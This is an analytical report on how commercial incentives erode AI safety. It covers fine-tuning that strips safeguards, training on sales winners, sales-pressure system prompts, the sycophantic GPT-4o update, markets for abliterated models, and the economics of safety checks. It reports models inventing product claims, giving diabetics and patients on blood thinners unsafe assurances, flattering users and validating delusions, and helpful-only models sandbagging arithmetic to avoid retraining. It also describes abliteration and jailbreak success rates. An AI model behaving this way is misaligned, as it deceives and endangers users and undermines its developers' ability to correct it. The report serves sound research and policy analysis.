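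Stanford HAI recommended in 2024 notifying customers that fine-tuning may remove safeguards. Its example was a firm that adapts a model for a school app without realising that the training has also removed safety measures. A notice costs almost nothing and would help a firm that wants to be careful, but it would have less effect on one that has no reason to spend money on the problem.

### Training on what sells

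In all these experiments, people chose the example replies before training began. A firm can also let its customers choose them, by generating several replies, seeing which sells best and training the model on that one. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how this process affects honesty.

In the sales version of their experiment, El and Zou gave a model descriptions of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon, told it to be truthful, and had it write two sales pitches for each product. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 customers with different life stories, who each read both pitches, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou fine-tuned the model only on the pitches that the majority preferred, together with the reasoning it had written before each one, and tested it on 1,024 new products. In two other versions, the model wrote campaign statements from the biographies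 of political candidates, or social-media posts from news articles.

Let a be a product description, m₁ and m₂ the two pitches, and y the number of the winning pitch. Training adjusts the model to minimise

L = −E[log π(m_y | a)],

where π(m_y | a) is the probability that the model writes the winning pitch when given the description, and E is the average over all products. A second method, which El and Zou call text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the customers thought. It subtracts λ E[Σᵢ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)] from L, where tᵢ is the comment of customer i and λ, which they set to 1, determines how much the comments count.

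Neither formula includes a term for truthfulness. The simulated customers couldn't check the claims either, because they saw the pitches but not the product description. If a false claim made a pitch more attractive, training would reinforce the claim along with the rest of the pitch.

El and Zou checked for harm using probes, in which GPT-4o read each message alongside its source and judged whether it contained a particular fault, such as misrepresenting the product. In one example, the source did not say what a watch's case was made of. The model didn't mention the material before training, but after training on text feedback it advertised "soft and flexible silicone".

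The table shows the results for text feedback. The win rate is the share of contests the trained model wins against its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement. Qwen is Qwen3-8B and Llama is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task and fault | Model | Win rate | Fault rate before | Fault rate after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
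| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.69% | 29.87% | +11.9% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | Llama | 54.9% | 23.02% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
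| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.60% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Llama | 52.4% | 0.98% | 1.37% | +39.8% |

The relative changes make some very small differences look large. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation, which the abstract highlights, amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. El and Zou averaged three runs of the probe, which flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the untrained model's pitches and 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's. The rise therefore depends almost entirely on one low reading for the untrained model.

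The abstract pairs that 14% with a 6.3% increase in sales, but the two numbers come from different training methods. Training on the winning pitches alone produced the 6.3% sales gain and raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. Training with text feedback, which produced the 14%, raised sales by 5.9 points.

Chance could also explain most of the other changes, if each message counts as a separate trial. The clear exception is Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose from about 17 posts to 49. Nine of the ten rows show an increase, which is more persuasive than most of the individual figures, but the rows are not independent because several describe the same messages.

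Two results fit the paper's argument badly. When El and Zou trained Qwen only on winning pitches, it won just 50.1% of sales contests, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. The extra false claims brought no commercial benefit, so competition can't easily explain them, and a rise from about 9 pitches to 15 may be chance. Llama's disinformation on social media fell by more than a quarter while its posts became more popular, so pleasing an audience doesn't always require inventing things.

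The results also changed when El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, income and similar characteristics instead of life stories. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, by averages of 18.0% and 19.3%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. Under text feedback, Llama's misrepresentation rose more than before, from 2.44% to 3.58%, and this time the trained model had more flagged pitches in every run. This result is better evidence about sales than the 14% in the abstract.

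El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches, one from Llama before training and one from Llama after training with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. If participants had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once or twice in 10,000 experiments.

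This shows that the sales gain carries over to people, at least when they don't have to spend their own money, but not that deception caused it. Only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches contained a misrepresentation the probe could detect. Even if every one of those pitches had won because of its misrepresentation, they would account for only about 1.3 of the 5.9 points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better writing or exaggeration too vague for the probe to flag. A firm could probably remove the false pitches before training and keep most of the extra sales.

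Small effects could still add up if a firm retrained its model every month. Suppose 2% of pitches contain a false claim, and a pitch with a false claim beats an honest one 60% of the time. About 2.4% of winning pitches would then contain one. If the retrained model reproduced that proportion and the firm repeated the process ten times, the share would reach about 11%. If false claims won only 40% of the time, perhaps because buyers returned the products, the share would fall instead. El and Zou trained for only one round, so their experiment doesn't test whether the effect accumulates. They also note that real users may know enough to penalise invented claims.

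### A sales instruction without any training

A firm can also put commercial pressure on a model without changing its parameters. Most chatbots run with a system prompt, standing instructions that the firm writes and the user normally doesn't see. In *The Missing Red Line* (2026), Petrova and Burden tested how eight models behaved when these instructions told them to sell.

Petrova and Burden wrote 32 situations in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail. In each, the products with the highest profit margins in the model's catalogue were also the most likely to harm the customer. Every situation came in five versions, for a total of 160. The mildest version was neutral, and the next asked the model to help customers find suitable products. The most extreme made revenue the only measure of success and told the model to leave out any warning that might make a customer hesitate. One AI model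 played the customer, and another scored the conversations from 1, for protecting the customer, to 10, for complying fully with the harmful instructions. Petrova and Burden counted scores of 7 or more as catastrophic failures.

Under the most extreme instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 never failed in this way and GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of cases. The failure rates for the other six models were 17% for Llama 3.3 70B, 26% for Mistral Large, 27% for Qwen 3 235B, 29% for DeepSeek V3.2, 32% for Gemini 3 Pro and 41% for Grok 4.1. Gemini told a diabetic customer that a high-sugar supplement was "perfectly safe for your condition". Grok told someone taking blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and discouraged them from asking a doctor.

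The title refers to the finding that models were no more careful when the possible harm was greater. For five of the eight models, harmful compliance increased with the severity of the possible harm. But the situations differed in product, customer and subject as well as severity. Several models did worst in healthcare, where mistakes can be deadly, so poor handling of medical questions, rather than indifference to severity, may explain part of the pattern.

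Because Claude Opus 4.5 was also the judge, Petrova and Burden checked whether bias explained its perfect record by having GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 450 conversations from related situations. All three judges rated Claude models above the others by similar margins. Human scores for 100 conversations also agreed closely with Claude Opus 4.5's. This is fairly good evidence of a real difference between the models, though most of them now have successors that may behave differently.

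Some failures had nothing to do with selling. Under neutral instructions to put the customer's safety first, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan a secret trip to Syria, including a fake exchange programme to deceive the parents. The test required the simulated customer to steer the conversation towards trouble. So sales pressure doesn't explain all the failures that occurred under it. Failures without sales pressure must have been rare, though, because scores under neutral instructions averaged only 1.08.

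The most extreme instructions are deliberate, since the firm explicitly tells the model to leave out warnings. The milder ones are closer to what an ordinary retailer might write without meaning harm. Under the second-mildest instructions, which only mentioned highlighting premium products where appropriate, Grok coached an influencer to market a supplement as a "natural insulin alternative" to people with type 1 diabetes, who need insulin to survive.

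A bad instruction is much easier to correct than bad training. The travel agency can delete a sentence from its system prompt and test the chatbot again the same day. If it has trained its model on conversations that ended in sales, it can't undo that training by deleting a sentence. Many firms will train a model on past sales and then tell it to sell more. Neither El and Zou nor Petrova and Burden tested that combination.

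### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known case involved OpenAI itself rather than a downstream firm. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

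OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning: the model writes replies, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed the model's memory and used fresher data. OpenAI believes that these and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

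The tests before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mainly covered malicious users seeking direct help with harm. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

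The trial with users could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, and a model trained to win approval tends to do well in a test of approval. The clinic that checks only its model's medical score and a shop that trains its chatbot on completed sales and then judges it by sales make a similar mistake.

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

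The case is weaker evidence of cause than a controlled experiment, because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no measurements of their separate effects. It said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Its account is still unusually useful, because companies rarely explain how they came to release a model they later withdrew.

It also shows that a developer may withdraw a change that users appear to like. OpenAI had expert testers, staff watching how people used the new model, and an older version ready to restore. OpenAI also ran the model on its own computers, so it could replace the model for everyone within a day. The travel agency may have one employee looking after its chatbot, and that employee may see only booking figures.

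## The sale of models with their safeguards removed

Some developers deliberately weaken a model's safety behaviour and advertise the result, unlike OpenAI, which did not intend its GPT-4o update to make the model flatter users and withdrew it within days. Most of these developers give their models away on Hugging Face, while a smaller number of firms charge for access.

### Counting the models

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for models whose names, tags or documentation contained words such as "uncensored" or "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025, when the site held over two million models, the search had found 8,608 repositories (folders that usually hold one model each) in 1,303 accounts. Growth was fastest in the second half of 2024 and later slowed, perhaps because fewer notable new models were appearing for people to alter. The search words included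 "roleplay", so the total probably includes some storytelling models whose safeguards nobody had removed. It also misses altered models described in other words.

The five largest accounts supply 60.6% of the downloads that Sokhansanj could trace, and the twenty largest supply 85.8%. Judging by their names, most belong to individuals or small teams.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* and found a higher number. They collected 17,104 models and trained software to classify each one from its documentation and from the models and datasets its maker had used. The software labelled 11,598 as uncensored. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of these and judged them all correctly labelled. But their definition covers any model without safeguards, including models that never had any. The most popular model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is an original release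 with about 20 million downloads. About three quarters of the entries are compressed copies of other models.

The most recent count, from the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), is over 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. This count covers only one removal technique, which accounted for 548 of the models that Lin and colleagues found by mid-2025. Some of the tenfold rise may therefore come from makers switching to it. Removal has also become easier, because free software can now do it automatically in a few minutes.

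To test whether altered models behave as their names suggest, Sokhansanj sent 50 unsafe requests to 20 of them and to five unaltered models. GPT-5 judged the replies. In a sample of 300, it agreed with Sokhansanj 99.7% of the time about whether the model had complied. The altered models complied, at least partly, with 80.0% of requests on average, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. One unaltered DeepSeek model complied with 39%; the other four averaged about 14%.

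The 80% figure combines political censorship with protection against harm. One request was for a phishing script aimed at elderly people, and another was for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which breaks only Chinese rules. Compliance with requests for instructions that would directly help somebody do harm rose from almost zero to over 75%, though there were only a handful of these requests. The altered models still refused many requests for racist or sexist material, perhaps because their makers were less interested in removing those refusals.

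### What downloads show about money

Downloads from Hugging Face are free, so they indicate interest but not willingness to pay. They also don't measure the number of users, because someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it afresh each time, while a firm can download it once and serve thousands of customers. Sokhansanj traced 43.1 million downloads for the whole collection, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Interest has probably grown since then. Tech Times UK's *Millions Flock to Uncensored AI as Developers Tear Down Chatbot Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports over 10 million downloads for altered versions of one newer model, Alibaba's Qwen4-35B.

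Lin and colleagues offer better evidence about money because they also looked for businesses using the models. They started with seven directories of AI products and confirmed that 52 web services ran on models from their list. Eighteen sold credits, 19 sold subscriptions and 15 were free. About 70% also offered ordinary models, so some of their customers may have been paying for those.

Erotic role-play was the most common product, offered by thirty-seven services, while ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. The paper classes all erotic role-play as a malicious service, so the "cybercrimes" in its subtitle include a good deal of fiction that is lawful in many countries. But one service had reportedly hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse, and people kept finding ways round its rules after it began removing the prompts.

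That service had about 14,000 active users and charged from $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Lin and colleagues searched its discussion forum and found 183 accounts that reported paying at some point since September 2023. If all 183 were still subscribing at the lowest price, the service would earn about $3,700 a month from them. If all 14,000 users paid that price, it would earn about $280,000. The true amount could be almost anywhere between these figures, even though this is one of the better-documented cases.

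Lin and colleagues also searched 16,106 listings on three criminal forums and found 32 that mentioned models from their list. About 20 of these promoted services. In the others, experienced members explained how to set up a free alternative at home, so the people with the most harmful purposes may not be paying anyone. A search by model name would miss sellers who hide which model they use.

Hosting an altered model for paying customers was rare until recently. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on the OpenRouter marketplace. A year later, one reseller offered an altered version of the same large model from several competing providers.

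### Abliteration

The clearest commercial case is Abliteration, a startup in Palo Alto, California, that began in 2025 and promises AI that "doesn't say no". On 31 August 2026 it launched its own altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released earlier that month. Customers use the altered model over the internet. According to Wright, Abliteration advertised it for offensive cyber work, testing AI agents and red teaming (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses).

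GLM-5.3 is unusually good at developing cyberattacks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that their employer, Anthropic, had released only to selected defenders. When asked to turn known flaws in a browser component into complete attacks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026).

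Abliteration's customers could often have got similar help from the original model. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. For this model, then, removing the safeguards mostly saves customers some effort, and much of the added danger comes from Z.ai's decision to release the model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, since it competes with Z.ai. Wright (2026) argues in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that American fears about open-weight models are at least as much about competition as about safety.

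The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, is aimed at security teams, content moderators, machine-learning researchers, makers of synthetic training data, and defence and government contractors. Buyers need not belong to any of these groups, and anyone can sign up to try the model free. The search terms embedded in the page, which include "unfiltered ai chat" and "claude refused prompt alternative", suggest a wider audience, since an annoyed individual might type them into a search engine.

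A spokesperson for Abliteration told Wright that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm and can't produce images or video. The company can therefore keep refusals when it wants to, and it has kept them on two subjects where a scandal would be severe and few respectable customers would complain about the refusals. It has no comparable ban on writing attack software, which is one of the things it sells.

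Customers can add their own rules through an optional layer outside the model, which checks each request and can allow, refuse, rewrite or redact it, or pass it to a person. A hospital could use this to remove patients' names. Because the customer writes the rules, they protect it from its own staff and users but don't protect anyone from the customer. Abliteration also advertises that it keeps no data by default, which suits firms with confidential work but would make it harder for the company to discover misuse afterwards.

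Critics objected mainly to how openly the product was sold. Ejaaz Ahamadeen, an investor and podcast host, called it a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market of firms offering the same thing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, was alarmed that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Wright thought it reckless to respond to excessive refusals by removing safeguards altogether. None of them pointed to a crime committed with the product, which had been on sale for about two days.

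The company's co-founder replied that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do to "move as fast as possible", SC Media's *abliteration ai launches service for uncensored ai models* reports. In October the company released a cheaper version. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026) notes that the release came in the same week that two serious flaws were disclosed in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. Cheaper attack tools would help people exploit such flaws and help website owners check whether they had fixed them.

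Other sellers address criminals directly. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a model subscription that the security company Sophos found advertised in August 2026 for $35 to $75 a month. The seller claimed to have built the model himself, but Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was a version of Alibaba's Qwen. When Sophos asked the model on the cheapest tier for a program that secretly controls another person's computer, it supplied the code, though Sophos did not check that the code worked. This seller and Abliteration may both be reselling Chinese open-weight models. Abliteration does not address criminals directly, and as an American company with a public address it has more to lose from a bad customer, but criminals can use its service too until it checks who its customers are.

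### Whether legitimate use requires general sale

Some legitimate work requires models that refuse less. A security tester has to write working attacks, and a moderation team needs thousands of realistic threats and insults to train a filter. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, told NPR that police may want to simulate how a terrorist would plan. Developers use helpful-only models to find out what a new model could do if misused, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could answer. Lin and colleagues found 229 free programs that used models from their list. Most had harmless purposes, such as processing documents, and only 14 were designed for what the paper calls malicious services.

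These uses differ in how much removal they require. Abliteration illustrates its synthetic-data service with a request for 10,000 customer conversations about refunds and billing, which few ordinary models would refuse. A moderation team needs material that ordinary models decline to write, but it could buy a finished dataset from a seller that checks the contents, instead of unlimited access to the model. A security tester needs to work with the model itself, trying one attack after another.

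Even the tester may not need a product that anyone can buy, since registered organisations can evidently do a great deal of useful security work without one. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable models for this work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders admitted to Anthropic's programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

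Registration leaves some people out, however. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, complains that defenders were denied the best model just as attackers gained capable open-weight ones. A two-person security firm in Nairobi may have honest clients but be unable to join an American company's programme. It could alter an open-weight model itself, but GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and needs far more computing power than a small office owns. A hosted service is useful to such a firm, and would be just as useful if the seller first asked for proof of the firm's business. The firm's exclusion is therefore a reason for broader and fairer checks on buyers rather than for selling to everyone.

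Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software that automates removal, makes a different argument, which no check on buyers could answer. He told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structures forever". This argument has some force for political censorship and fiction, but less for instructions that help somebody kill, because those give people power over others' lives. It also supports letting people have such models, which they can already download for free, but is no particular reason to let a business run them for strangers.

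Commercial sellers add convenience, mainly for people who lack the skill or the computers to remove the safeguards themselves. Some of these customers are small security firms, and some are would-be attackers. Nobody has published figures on how many of each there are.

### The seller's economics

A seller of altered models avoids the industry's largest cost, training, because the developer has already paid for it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under a permissive licence and probably receives nothing from Abliteration's sales. A stricter licence might not have changed that, since Lin and colleagues found that 25 of the 52 services they studied used models whose licences did not allow such use.

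Removing a model's safeguards is cheap. Vonk puts the cost of removing them from GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of the safety behaviour from a smaller, 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 in 2024.

If A is the cost of alteration, p the price per million tokens and h the cost of running the model for that many tokens, the seller recovers the cost of alteration after A / (p − h) million tokens. A reseller charges $5.25 per million tokens for Abliteration's model. This example assumes, for simplicity, that Abliteration receives all of it and that running the model costs $4.25, which is an invented figure. The margin is then $1 per million tokens, so the seller recovers a $1,200 alteration cost after 1,200 million tokens. If each customer used 10 million tokens a month, 120 customers would cover that cost in a month. If the seller had instead spent $50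 million training its own model, it would need almost 3,500 years to recover the money from the same customers.

The low cost also attracts rivals. According to the law firm Akerman, Weidmann told the *Financial Times* that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The first seller of an altered model may therefore face competition within a day. Competition should push p down towards h, until nobody earns much from the removal itself. The reseller that offers one altered model from several providers lets customers choose between them on price. Abliteration's release of a cheaper version less than two months after its main launch may be another sign of this pressure, though that version could also simply run on a smaller model.

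The remaining profit has to come from the ordinary advantages of a hosting company that are harder to copy, such as fast computers, reliable service, a known name, or the control layer that Abliteration sells to businesses. The best measure of what removal is worth would be the difference in price between the altered and unaltered GLM-5.3 from the same host on the same terms. Even if customers paid nothing extra, removal would still be worthwhile for a small host because it would attract people whom larger hosts turn away.

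Falling prices don't reduce the harm to outsiders and may increase it, because more people can afford the service. In a hypothetical example, a seller earns a margin of $100,000 a month, its customers gain another $150,000 beyond what they pay, and outsiders suffer $300,000 in harm from fraud and break-ins. Society loses $50,000 a month. If the customers included more security testers and gained $250,000, society would come out $50,000 ahead. The seller earns $100,000 in both cases, so nobody can judge from its profits whether the product does more good than harm.

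A seller that wanted to reduce the harm would have to vet its customers, which costs money and drives some of them to rivals that don't. A scrupulous firm might do it anyway, or might find that banks and government contractors prefer a supplier that does, but the firms that a scandal would hurt least have little reason to follow.

### Why removal can make a worse product

Customers also have reason to be wary of these models. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examined five models that had been trained or altered to comply with every request, and found that most had faults a paying customer would notice. The five were an openly published version of Qwen3-32B, an abliterated version of the newer Qwen3.5, and versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

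The most awkward fault for a business was poor steerability, meaning that the models didn't reliably change their behaviour when instructed to. Most of them helped with harmful requests even when a system prompt told them to refuse, although they obeyed other system prompts. A travel agency that bought such a model to avoid needless refusals could not restore the important ones by asking for them in the system prompt. It would need a separate filter, which may be partly why Abliteration sells one.

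Most of the models also went along with users' delusions. Training a model never to refuse seems to have taught it not to question absurd statements either. People who want company may enjoy this flattery, as users enjoyed GPT-4o's, so it may not hurt sales of role-play services. But it would make a model less useful to a researcher who needs to know when an idea is wrong.

The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often declined harmful requests. When it did comply, it tended to express regret if the user asked about it, as did the altered Qwen3-32B. More alarmingly, the altered Qwen3-32B sometimes answered ordinary questions by suggesting dangerous or criminal acts or expressing a wish for world domination. The abliterated Qwen3.5 was also somewhat misaligned, though less strikingly.

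Abliteration says on its website that everything in GLM-5.3 except the refusals is "left alone", so its reasoning and coding ability carry over. That may be true of coding. Sokhansanj found that only about 3% of replies from altered models were nonsense or errors. But the study of helpful-only models gives reason to doubt that removing safeguards usually leaves a model's judgement unchanged. That study did not test Abliteration's product, and the faults it found varied greatly between models.

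Buyers who want to escape political censorship may also be disappointed. The abliterated Qwen3.5 no longer refused questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, but it often gave answers that strongly favoured the party, especially in Chinese. A user who asks about Tiananmen Square and gets propaganda may be worse informed than one who gets a refusal, because a refusal makes the censorship obvious.

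To find out where the faults came from, the researchers trained three models to comply with harmful requests, and many of the same problems appeared. As a control, they repeated part of the training with harmless examples instead. Those models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment. Harmless fine-tuning did much less damage here than in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, perhaps because the models were newer or the examples were different.

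The researchers then wrote a description of how a good helpful-only model should behave, and trained models on it as well. The resulting models showed less misalignment, rarely expressed regret about their answers, and were better at refusing when told to. They still validated delusions, although the researchers had tried to prevent this. Some versions also deliberately did badly on arithmetic when led to expect that a good score would get them retrained.

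The faults therefore limit the market only as long as sellers leave them unfixed. Fixing them takes more skill and testing than a $1,200 alteration, which puts it beyond most hobbyists. A hosting company could afford the work, and rivals could not copy the improved model because customers never receive its parameters. Better behaviour might then give a seller a lasting advantage, which removing the safeguards alone does not. The businesses most likely to pay for it are those that want to decide when a model refuses.

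## Why fine-tuning services check customers' models, or stop checking

A fine-tuning service can test a model it has trained before letting the customer use it, and can withhold the model if it is dangerous. OpenAI and Microsoft both do this. Services that fine-tune open-weight models mostly leave testing to their customers, perhaps because the service would pay for the check while other people got most of the benefit.

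### The checks at OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft fine-tunes OpenAI's models for customers of its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a guide written for GPT-4o and older models, describes two checks. The first, before training, screens the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm. If any are above a set level of severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. OpenAI also screens training data, and a customer quotes its rejection message in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. According to the message, either too many examples break OpenAI's usage policies or the file is an attempt to make the model produce outputs that do.

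Screening can stop a customer from training a model on harmful material, but it can't prevent harmless examples from accidentally removing safety behaviour. Both companies therefore test the finished model too. Microsoft's software runs simulated conversations with it and looks for harmful replies in the same four categories. OpenAI uses 13 categories, including threats, sexual content involving minors, instructions for self-harm, propaganda and advice on committing illicit acts. Neither guide gives the pass marks.

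If a model fails, the company blocks its deployment and names the categories responsible, so that the customer can change the data and try again. Microsoft's customers cannot change the thresholds, even if they have arranged their own filter settings for other uses of Azure. This could be awkward for a firm training a model to recognise hate speech, because it needs examples of it in the training data.

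Microsoft's categories leave out malware and fraud, two of the subjects where Qi and colleagues found fine-tuned models gave the most harmful answers. Microsoft's categories would also miss the travel agency's chatbot helping a father take his daughter abroad in secret, though OpenAI's category for illicit acts might catch it. Neither list covers answers that mislead customers, so a chatbot that had learned to invent product features would probably pass both tests. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations as well.

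Microsoft charges nothing when either check blocks a job. If the finished model fails its check, Microsoft has paid for training that nobody will use, so it has a financial reason to screen the data first. OpenAI's guide does not state who pays for a blocked job. If the customer pays, OpenAI loses less by blocking too many models, and the customer has more reason to clean its data.

### Complaints about harmless data

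The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* wrote that OpenAI had rejected a dataset for GPT-4.1 mini and several related models, although the same dataset had worked with GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation tool, at a very strict setting, had flagged none of the examples. The customer called the data clean but did not post any of it. OpenAI's screening may also look for patterns across a whole file, which a tool that checks one example at a time would miss. A second complaint in the thread was that a customer can spend time and money on a dataset "only to have the same data set blocked a month later".

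The thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* describes a similar case. The training examples paired questions about data analysis with plans for doing the analysis. A model trained on them passed OpenAI's tests, but a later one trained on the same data with the same settings failed. According to a reply in the thread, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests that the check was at fault. Chance may also contribute to such reversals, since Fraser and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model can behave differently when tested twice.

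Sometimes the check produces no result. In *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer describes three jobs in which training finished but the safety test ended in an internal error, even after repeated attempts. The customer didn't know whether the models were usable, and pointed to similar reports from other users in February 2026.

These threads show that checks delay and annoy honest customers, but not how often, because people seldom post to say that their model passed. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reports that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models by April 2024. At that volume, a check that wrongly blocked one job in a thousand would have given hundreds of customers reason to complain.

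### When a check pays for itself

A simple rule shows when a profit-seeking service would run a check. Let s be the share of jobs that would yield a harmful model, h the harm from each such job, and b the fraction of that harm that the service bears, through lawsuits, lost business or damage to its name. (The letters b and c had other meanings in the travel agency's calculation.) A check that catches every harmful model saves the service s·h·b per job on average. Let c be the cost of running the check, f the share of harmless jobs it wrongly blocks, and m the profit lost on each of those. The check pays for the service if

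s·h·b > c + f·m.

In an invented example, one job in 1,000 yields a harmful model (s = 0.001), and each harmful model does $50,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $50 per job. The check costs $0.50 and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless jobs, at a loss of $100 each, so it costs the service $0.50 + 0.02 × $100 = $2.50 per job. The expected harm is 20 times that cost, but the check is profitable only if the service bears more than 5% of the harm (b > 5%). A service that expected to bear 3% would save $1.50 per job by checking and spend $2.50, so it would do better not to check.

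The next table changes one invented figure at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected harm per job | Cost of the check per job | b above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $50 | $2.50 | 5% |
| The check wrongly blocks 1% of harmless jobs instead of 2% | $50 | $1.50 | 3% |
| Each wrongly blocked job costs $1,000 in profit instead of $100 | $50 | $20.50 | 41% |
| One job in 10,000 is harmful instead of one in 1,000 | $5 | $2.50 | 50% |

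Turning away honest customers accounts for $2.00 of the $2.50 cost in the original example, so cheaper computing would change little, whereas a more accurate check would help both the service and its customers. The check also has to catch harmful models. If it caught only half of them, the service would need to bear 10% of the harm before checking was worth the cost.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of s for any service. A service that doesn't test its customers' models can't measure its own s, and may honestly believe that s is close to zero.

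The rule also leaves out customers who want a check. A bank or a school might pay $3 for a report on how fine-tuning had changed its model's refusals. If the service sold the report and let the customer decide whether to deploy the model, it would block nobody, so f·m would be zero. The $3 would cover the $0.50 cost even if b were also zero. But a report prevents harm only if the customer acts on it, and the customers who most need to be stopped are the least likely to buy one.

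The value of b probably depends a good deal on where the finished model runs. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 runs on OpenAI's computers and carries OpenAI's model name, so people would quickly connect a scandal to OpenAI. If a customer downloads a fine-tuned Qwen model and runs it on its own computers, few people will ever learn which service trained it. Legal liability could raise b for both kinds of service.

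### Terms for fine-tuning open-weight models

Thinking Machines runs Tinker, the service that charged the travel agency $49. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) give the company "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor what customers do. The company accepts no responsibility to the customer for the creation of fine-tuned models, and the customer must cover the company's losses from claims that arise from the customer's fine-tuning. If the girl's mother sued Thinking Machines over the chatbot's advice, the agency would have to pay the company's legal bills and any damages. If the agency had its own claim against Thinking Machines, it could normally recover no more than $100 or a year's fees, whichever was greater, which in this case would be $100.

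The indemnity lowers b in the rule, but not to zero, because the mother never agreed to the terms and can sue anyone the law allows. A small agency might also be unable to pay a large judgment, which would leave Thinking Machines to pay the rest.

Together AI's terms of May 2026 are similar in most respects. The company may monitor use, the customer is responsible for inputs and outputs, and the company's liability for most claims is limited to a year's payments. Together AI promises to defend customers, up to $1 million, if they are sued because its service infringes a patent, copyright or trade secret, but it makes no such promise about harmful advice. Customers can also choose to have Together AI store none of their data or outputs, which makes misuse harder to investigate, as Abliteration's policy does.

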